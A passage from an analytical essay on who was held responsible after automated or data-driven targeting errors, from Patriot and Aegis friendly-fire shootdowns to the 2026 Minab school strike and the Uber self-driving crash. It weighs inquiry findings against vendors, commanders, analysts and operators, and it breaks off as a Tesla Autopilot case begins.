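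Either of two IFF codes could have saved the aircraft. The Tornado's encrypted code failed, probably because of a power fault that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could not check the simpler code, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, because nobody had loaded the current settings.

The board mainly treated the crew as having followed their rules. Ivor Caplin, the British defence minister responsible, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the failed transponder, the wide criteria and the weak rules of engagement (Caplin, 2004). According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's own investigation stressed the British transponder and found no negligence. The two militaries had shared their evidence, so their accounts differed largely in emphasis. FlightGlobal called the operators newly trained, while the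 RAF board considered them fully trained but for the wrong threats.

Eleven days later another Patriot killed Nathan White, the Navy pilot whose widow sued Raytheon. The system misidentified his Hornet as a ballistic missile while he was flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). Accounts differ on how much of the decision to fire was made by a person. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without realising that the battery was set to fire automatically. The Army already knew about the Tornado by then, which further weakened the case for blaming individual crew members and strengthened the case for blaming whoever decided how to run the system.

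In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot's performance. The board credited Patriot with real success against Iraqi missiles, but found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust it. It wanted operators to have more control. It also found that IFF had worked badly in many exercises before the war, and said it was puzzled that no one had properly fixed the problem.

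The panel counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Suppose every flight had passed in front of a Patriot radar and the software had wrongly labelled one in a thousand as a missile. It would have produced 41 false alarms and 9 correct warnings, so about 18% of its warnings would have been right. For half to be right, the software could have mislabelled no more than about one flight in 4,600. This is the same problem as in the example of the drone over the quiet road. The problem was foreseeable from the air plan, which the operators did not write.

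There is no public record of the US military punishing anyone over either shootdown. The Pentagon asked for changes to Patriot's software and procedures and continued to buy the system.

### The *Gettysburg* and its own carrier's jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The two crew members of one jet ejected and the jet was lost, but nobody died. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

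The *Gettysburg* carried a modern version of Aegis, and identification was again part of the problem. The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. They tagged the jets as "unknown", then identified them as anti-ship cruise missiles of the kind that the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had been firing that night. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly on the voyage, and Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on duty did not know that IFF was not working, so the missing data seemed to reflect something about the aircraft rather than a fault on the ship.

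The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not correct one another. The carrier's staff got their first sign of trouble when a military lawyer noticed that a supposed missile was showing as friendly. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

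Investigators put most of the blame on the captain of the *Gettysburg*. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), but also found fault throughout the chain of command, including too much trust in the ship's technology. They thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, which was a lot to expect when both missiles left the ship within about a minute. Their criticism of the preparations is stronger, because the ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed the report that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk.

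The two captains' treatment is hard to reconcile. Both trusted a team that had given them a false picture. Fogarty judged Rogers by what his crew had told him and found that he had acted prudently. The *Gettysburg* investigators judged their captain by the "totality of information available" to him, including faults that he could have understood and reduced. Rogers made the wrong decision by that standard, because the correct altitude was on a console a few feet away, while the captain of the *Gettysburg* might have escaped blame under Fogarty's. Some of the difference is fair, since Rogers was in a gun battle and his ship's equipment was in good order. But it may also have mattered that the *Gettysburg* shot down an American aircraft, whose crew could complain. Air Force Times reports that aircrew accounts leaked online because the flyers saw no accountability.

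It is not clear whether the captain, Justin Hodges, was disciplined. Air Force Times reports that he was "relieved" in January 2025, which in a navy can mean either dismissal or an ordinary change of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he left after a standard two-year tour. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against everyone involved, but added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

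The investigators also found that other warships had the same IFF problem in their Aegis software, and the Navy told The War Zone and other outlets that it had spent more than $55 million on corrections. The officers praised their "industry partners" for fixing the code quickly, and the Navy appears to have paid for the work. The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions neither the software faults nor the repairs. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake.

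### Belgrade, Kunduz, Kabul and Tehran

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs hit their assigned coordinates, but a CIA officer trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency from its street address had picked the wrong building, and the military's databases still listed the embassy at its old site. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees, some of them managers. A committee reviewing the NATO campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised against an investigation. It held that the aircrew were not responsible because others had given them the wrong target, and that senior leaders were not criminally responsible because another agency had misinformed them. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and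 $28 million for the building.

On 3 October 2015, six years after Colonel Klein ordered the tanker strike near Kunduz, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the city and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building held by the Taliban but had moved to a wider orbit to avoid a possible missile. From there, the correct coordinates pointed their sensor at an empty field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to fit the description. The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, but the crew had taken off early without it. Headquarters had the list and received the hospital's coordinates just before the attack, but did not notice that they matched a site on it. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures from counselling to removal from command. It brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had meant to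 hit a hospital.

The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours and mistaken his ordinary errands for preparations for a bombing. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found confirmation bias and poor communication but no breach of the law, and noted that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch. Senior commanders recommended no punishments, and the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, accepted their advice. The strike followed hours of observation, yet it led to less discipline than one by a crew working at night with a failed data link.

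On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, a Revolutionary Guards air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had taken off from Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. Iran's civil aviation authority reported that the crew had moved their launcher and not realigned it, so the airliner appeared to come from a different direction. The operator could not reach his superiors and fired without permission. A Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people, sentencing the launcher's commander to a reported 13 years and the others to between one and three. Many of the families rejected the trial because it held no senior official responsible, even though someone had decided to leave Tehran's airspace open to airliners that night.

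| Case | What the system or data showed | What people believed | Whom the inquiry faulted | Who was punished | The maker or data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 (290 dead) | Airliner climbing, civilian code | F-14 descending to attack | Iran; crew made errors but none culpable | Nobody; one censure withdrawn | Lawsuit failed; display changes advised |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 (3 dead) | Wrong coordinates; embassy at its old address | Yugoslav arms agency | CIA targeting staff; gaps in databases | One CIA officer dismissed, six reprimanded | The CIA was the supplier |
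| Patriot, 2003 (3 dead in two shootdowns) | Friendly aircraft classed as missiles | Incoming missiles | Criteria, rules, training, communications, IFF | Nobody, as far as is known | Lawsuit failed; software changes advised |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 (42 dead) | Sensor pointed at an empty field | Taliban-held building | Aircrew, ground force and headquarters | 16 people, including a general | No known consequence |
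| Flight 752, 2020 (176 dead) | Wrong bearing from a misaligned launcher | Incoming cruise missile | Launcher crew | Ten people convicted | No known consequence |
| Kabul, 2021 (10 dead) | Video of a car and its driver | Bomber preparing an attack | Confirmation bias and communication | Nobody | No known consequence |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 (none dead) | Jets tagged "unknown"; IFF and data link faulty | Incoming cruise missiles | Captain most; also crew, staff and admiral | Not disclosed | Navy spent over $55 million on fixes |

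### Written rules and learned ones

As far as is publicly known, no machine-learned label caused any of these errors. Aegis and Patriot were automated, but engineers had written down the conditions under which the computer would attach a label or recommend a shot. In Belgrade and Kabul, people identified the targets themselves from maps, files and video. The software that mislabelled the drillers' truck instead derived its conditions from thousands of example images.

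The RAF board could compare Patriot's criteria with a list of Iraqi weapons and conclude that the criteria were too broad. A neural network contains no list of criteria, so investigators would have to run the same version of the software on the recorded images, change the angle or the background, and see when the label changed. They would also need the training images. If the vendor had updated the model since the strike and kept no copy of the old version, investigators could not reproduce the error.

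The human part of these cases would change little with an AI system. In an imagined scenario in *Small Wars Journal* (2025), an AI system flags a convoy as hostile with 92% confidence, and operators with seconds to decide accept its advice. A separate intelligence cell, working over a slow voice link, discovers just in time that the vehicles belong to allies. Apart from the percentage, most of this could have happened on the *Gettysburg*. Experiments on trust in machines have examined why people accept such labels. The inquiries also show how one weak piece of evidence comes to look like several, which a laboratory would easily miss. On the *Vincennes*, a single stray code led to an announcement, then to a label on the big screen, and then became the reason people believed reports of a dive.

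Missing replies were also a common problem. The airliner did not answer radio calls, the Tornado did not answer IFF, and the *Gettysburg* could not reliably receive the replies that would have identified its own jets. In each case, people or software treated the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy. A learned system can make the same mistake if its training data contain few friendly aircraft with broken transponders. After friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asked whether the jets had failed to send their IFF codes or someone on the receiving end had failed to recognise them.

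### Do inquiries spare designers and commanders?

The claim that inquiries fault operators fits Flight 752 best. It partly fits the *Vincennes* case, where Fogarty traced the false picture to sailors at their consoles but excused them. The Patriot inquiries contradict it. The RAF board gave more weight to the criteria, rules and training than to anything the crew had done, and the Defense Science Board did much the same. In the Belgrade case, the aircrew were cleared and the people who had supplied the location were blamed.

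Inquiries have sometimes blamed commanders too. The *Gettysburg* investigators blamed the captain more than his sailors and criticised an admiral, and the Kunduz hospital inquiry led to action against a general. But a cruiser's captain is hardly a remote commander, because he approves the shot himself. This suggests that inquiries fault commanders who are close to the decision but seldom punish those who set the conditions months earlier. Nobody is known to have lost a post for sending a Patriot battery to war without its communications equipment, or for giving ships in the Gulf their first airline timetable only five days before the *Vincennes* fired. Wikoff's admission about the *Gettysburg* is unusual, and no public penalty followed it.

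These seven cases are famous, and they are too few to give a rate. Governments may also be quicker to publish findings that suit them. Still, the pattern for designers has no exceptions. Four inquiries or reviews found something wrong with the equipment or its software, but as far as is known, no maker lost money and no maker's employee lost a job as a result.

One reason is that a military board can recommend discipline for soldiers and sailors but not for a company's engineers. Another is that boards tend to check whether a system worked as designed. When Fogarty wrote that Aegis had functioned as designed, he ruled out a manufacturing defect but not a design defect, even though his own recommendations described a different design. A board examining the drillers' case could likewise stop after reporting that the software had performed within its specifications.

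Officials can also have good reasons not to punish a vendor. The armed forces had often approved the design themselves, and a vendor that expects a penalty may be slower to admit a fault in software that other ships are using in combat. But a military that wants its vendor to bear part of the cost has to pass the findings to the officials who manage the contract, and there is no public sign that this happened in any of these cases.

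## Who was responsible for the Minab school strike?

Officials eventually gave the public some account of the mistake in each of those seven cases, but the Pentagon has not yet done so for the school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and no release or disciplinary action had become public by early December. Most of what outsiders know about how the school became a target comes from satellite images and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

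### From naval base to target

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A fence built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base, which stayed in use. The New York Times (2026) also found in satellite images that the watchtowers near the building had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls had appeared. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which directed the American campaign, testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base.

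An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, The Decoder reports. But the note was stored in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the "target coding" the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed to Centcom still labelled the building as military.

Each entry in the DIA's target database has a number and is assigned to an agency that must keep it up to date, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff.

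It is less clear how the entry became an approved target. One of the Post's sources said the military had identified the building as a factory, and another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area. The Post also reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting software, suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder reports roughly 1,000 suggestions on the first day. But a former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. These accounts are compatible if Maven took an old entry from the database and ranked it, in which case the software passed on a misidentification that people had made years earlier.

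People still had to approve the target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally look at such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone asked for that comparison or which officer approved the strike, though approval usually requires a three-star commander.

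On the morning of the attack, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons aged seven and eight, told the Post that he reached the school at around 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile struck. A local media organisation with government ties sat in on his interview. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

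### How many missiles, and how many dead?

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, July 2026) lists the number of munitions that hit the school as an unsolved question. Erfan (2026) reports two Tomahawks in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Middle East Eye reports that Iran's foreign ministry also implies two and calls the attack a "double-tap", meaning a second strike on the same place that often kills survivors and rescuers. Just Security describes three strikes. Karyanipak heard three or four explosions, but some may have come from the base. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* (2026) mentions reports that the whole attack hit 13 structures.

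The reported gaps between the missiles do not establish whether anyone ordered another launch after seeing the first one hit. Karyanipak remembered five or ten seconds between the first blast and the next two, which is far too short for anyone to assess the damage and fire again. Other accounts imply a longer gap, because people had time to take shelter before a later missile hit them. But a Tomahawk can take many minutes to fly from its ship, so a missile that hit several minutes after the first could have been launched before the first one landed.

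The death tolls conflict too. Doctors had at least 108 bodies by the end of the day, and state media soon reported 168 dead. Later Iranian state media reports, repeated by Egypt Independent, counted 168 children and 14 adults. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead in total. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, spent months checking names and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Airwars' figures are the most reliable because it identified everyone in its lower count by name. They contradict the claim that 168 children died, since even the upper total of 168 includes adults.

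### What the Pentagon's investigators reportedly found

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the unpublished inquiry in September 2026, based on interviews with officials involved in the inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the officials described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan's summary of the same account adds staff cuts. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) reports that some people at Centcom had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

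In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed people rather than AI. They said analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Klare (2026) recalls in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also blamed "human error in wartime".

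Both accounts trace the wrong label to records that people kept, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest. If software could easily have caught the error, as Albergotti says, it is understandable that Centcom's staff assumed it would. Bloomberg's sources probably knew more, since the investigators did not send their findings to Centcom until April.

A CNN report from July cited sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). If that platform was Maven, the software displayed the warning that Centcom's staff were expecting, and much more of the blame falls on the commanders. If it was a different program, the warning appeared in one program while some of the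 staff relied on another. Public accounts do not establish whether the platform was Maven, which is probably the most important missing fact for dividing blame between vendor and commander.

### The UN mission's finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, is the only official body to have published a legal finding on the strike. In its report of 14 September 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". The finding also covers a strike in the city of Lamerd, which hit a sports complex and homes and killed 22 civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

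The mission rejected the theory that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident. It concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026). Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission found the United States had acted recklessly. The conclusion that it aimed at the building does not mean that anyone knew it was a school.

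Amnesty International, quoted by Common Dreams, said in March that if the military did not know about the school, that would indicate gross negligence in planning. If it knew that a school stood beside the base and attacked without taking feasible precautions, such as striking at night, the attack would be recklessly indiscriminate. The mission stressed that the school was clearly identifiable, but that alone does not show that anyone looked. The ignored alerts that CNN reported would be better evidence of recklessness.

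Lawyers have criticised the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls it unconvincing, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. One difficulty is that a precise strike on one chosen building does not look indiscriminate in the ordinary sense. The mission's defenders could answer that an attack is also indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, and that a force that has not checked what a building is cannot claim to have directed its attack at such an objective. Lawyers also dispute whether recklessness is enough for a war crime under the Rome Statute.

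"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal court uses, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) points out. The mission's members wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev, so they had to judge what American officers knew without hearing from them.

### How accurate is Maven?

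There are no public accuracy figures for the version of Maven that Centcom used in Iran. In 2024 the journalist Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures predate the addition of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. They also measured how well software recognised vehicles in images, whereas the error at Minab was in a record.

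Evidence from real strikes is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars study, recounts a 2019 case from Syria that Manson first revealed. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, says he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home. Two of his friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but either the software or the people using it were wrong about who was inside.

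Shabibi mainly studies Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI, and finds no evidence that the software reduced it. This counts against the claim that AI targeting had already made American strikes safer. But it is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase, because the US military keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted. The increase may also have had other causes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and strikes became more frequent. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without it.

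The military may not be able to make that comparison either. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about a 2024 American strike that killed a student in Iraq, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes. If that is true, commanders have been using Maven without the records they would need to measure its error rate in combat.

### Palantir and Anthropic

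Palantir did not control the DIA's records, but it had some control over how Maven displayed them. For example, the software could show when someone last verified an entry, or stop a user from approving an entry that was too old. The company could also have foreseen the problem. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Post that he had been warning since the project's early days that the biggest challenge was supplying "current and accurate data".

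Palantir's answer about the data is therefore only a partial defence. The contract may well make the government responsible for the accuracy of the data. But something led Centcom's staff to believe that Maven would flag old information. If that belief came from Palantir's trainers or manuals, the company shares the blame. If it was clear from the manuals that Maven did no such check, the fault lies with whoever trained the staff or let them use the software without training. Palantir has also said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Outsiders can't test that claim without the contract, the manuals and the settings in use that day.

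Anthropic had less control. According to Albergotti, Maven used Claude to quickly scan and summarise relevant documents. Anthropic forbids using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance, but neither ban covers a list of targets that people approve. The company declined to comment to the Post in March. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

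His answer is plausible, since a supplier may be unable to see how the military uses its model on classified networks. When Anthropic's lawyers mentioned the attack on Iran in a lawsuit against the administration, they too cited media reports. But a company that does not know what its model did cannot rule out that the model contributed. Investigators would need to establish whether Claude summarised any document about the site, and whether the 2019 note was among the documents it could search. If the note was not among them, no improvement to the model would have helped.

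### The data agency and the analysts

The DIA had the best chance of preventing the strike, because somebody in American intelligence had known for almost seven years that one of the DIA's records was wrong. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note deserves little blame, unless a rule required them to correct the main database as well. More blame belongs to the managers who ran two systems without linking them, and to whoever was responsible for updating the entry. The CIA punished its own staff for a similar failure after the Belgrade embassy bombing, but the public doesn't know which organisation or person was responsible for updating the Minab entry.

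The Centcom analysts who prepared and reviewed targets could have compared recent images with old ones, but they had some excuse. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school, and the Post's sources thought that the volume of data may have overwhelmed them. The sports field and brightly painted walls were visible without any comparison, so Albergotti goes too far in saying that reviewers had little reason to doubt the label without older photos. How much blame the reviewers deserve depends on whether anyone gave them a recent image and enough time to study it.

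The sailors who launched the missiles probably had only coordinates to check. No reported fact supports blaming them, unless someone warned them while a missile could still be diverted.

### Commanders and political leaders

Centcom's commanders decided how many targets to strike on the first day and how many people would check them. *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that they had one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties when the war began. In a twelve-hour shift, that person could have spent 43 seconds on each of the roughly 1,000 targets that Maven suggested that day. Other people also reviewed targets, but the commanders could see that the workload was growing much faster than the staff who checked for civilians. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, and the commanders could also have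 predicted that some entries would be wrong in a campaign that large.

The United States helped choose the date of the war, so lack of time is a weak excuse for striking an unchecked building on the first day. Even if the base next door was an urgent target, planners could have taken the one building off the list until somebody had looked at it. If CNN's sources are right that senior commanders ignored alerts about old intelligence, those commanders are more to blame than anyone else in the chain. If no alert reached them, they are still to blame for the pace and the thin staffing, though less so. Investigators should be able to tell which is true from the record of who saw each alert and who dismissed it.

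Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth controlled the staffing at a higher level. He had sharply cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon set up at Congress's direction in late 2022. Wes Bryant, who led its work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped updates to no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools. People at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date, so Hegseth had reason to know what he was cutting.

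In Hegseth's defence, the wrong entry was years older than his appointment, and the lists were already outdated when Bryant worked on them. A current list might not have saved the school either, since the hospital in Kunduz was on a no-strike list when the gunship fired on it. The cuts did not create the error, but they removed one chance to catch it. To judge how much they mattered, investigators would have to find out whether the office had planned to review sites in Minab before the war.

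Hegseth and President Donald Trump bear more direct responsibility for what happened after the strike. According to CCTV's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was to blame. Yet Trump suggested in March, without evidence, that Iran might have fired the Tomahawk, and said in June, "I don't think it was us." Hegseth has said only that the report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". After the Kabul drone strike, the Pentagon admitted responsibility in less than a month.

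Secrecy may also have put more civilians at risk. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that Centcom restricted the investigators' interviews to a few officers while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. By early July, nobody had ordered the broader DIA review that normally follows such an event. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation, and another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about an earlier attack on Iran.

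Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wants an inquiry to examine all available information, whatever its classification, including mission records and video, and to establish which munition hit the school. That would show what happened on the day, but to divide the blame, the inquiry would also need the editing history of the database entry, Palantir's instructions to users, and the name of the officer who approved the target.

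## How was fault divided after car crashes?

The records that would show who was to blame for Minab are still secret. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published comparable records, accurate to tenths of a second. The NTSB had the car's sensor data, its software settings and video of the person behind the wheel, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses them to reconstruct the crash.

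Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted its own driving software to a Volvo SUV and employed Rafaela Vasquez as the operator, to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber was the vendor, but it also acted much like a military commander, because it chose the route and set the rules for its operators.

### The last 5.6 seconds

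The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then alternated several times between "other" and "vehicle" before changing to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again, without ever labelling her a pedestrian.

These changes did more harm than any single wrong label. The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would continue along its lane. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and it placed none of them in the car's path until the last second and a half. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could have detected that she was crossing, whatever label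 it gave her. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed.

The software had a class for pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it had continuously tracked the person as a pedestrian. Uber must have known about the hazard, since it trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

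The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the software didn't warn her that it had begun. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

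The speeds in the report imply that the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. Police tests showed that it could stop from its speed at that point in about 68 feet. At the strongest braking Uber's software allowed, it would have needed about 87 feet. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, assuming ideal sensors and varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

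Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent about a third of her driving time looking down, and looked up only a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had made such inattention more likely and harder to catch. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The few checks they made over about ten months caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

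### Who answered for Herzberg's death?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency, and traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors the Arizona transport department's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

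This ranking makes Uber look less responsible than the rest of the report does. The board also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and a company that relies on them to do it can expect mistakes. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". But Vasquez did more than let her attention drift, since she knew that Uber banned phones and the streaming began before she drove onto a public road.

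Federal law bars the board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, and prosecutors had to reach their own conclusions. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which covers Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote a one-page letter finding "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the company had been careful enough or had been careless but not criminally so.

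Polk sent the question of charging Vasquez back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. Newsday (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer blamed Uber for leaving her alone in the car, saying the crash had been "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

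The plea also left a factual dispute unresolved. Vasquez first told the NTSB that moments before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, on which drivers noted unusual events. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone. If that was true, Uber's messaging system had helped to distract her, and a jury might have judged her less harshly.

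Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days of the crash, according to Vanian's *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (2018). Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with Family of Victim of Driverless Accident* (2018) identifies the relatives as her daughter and husband. The terms are secret. The family avoided years in court, but no judge or jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

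### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a percentage of the fault for a crash involving its Autopilot system. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides accepted before trial.

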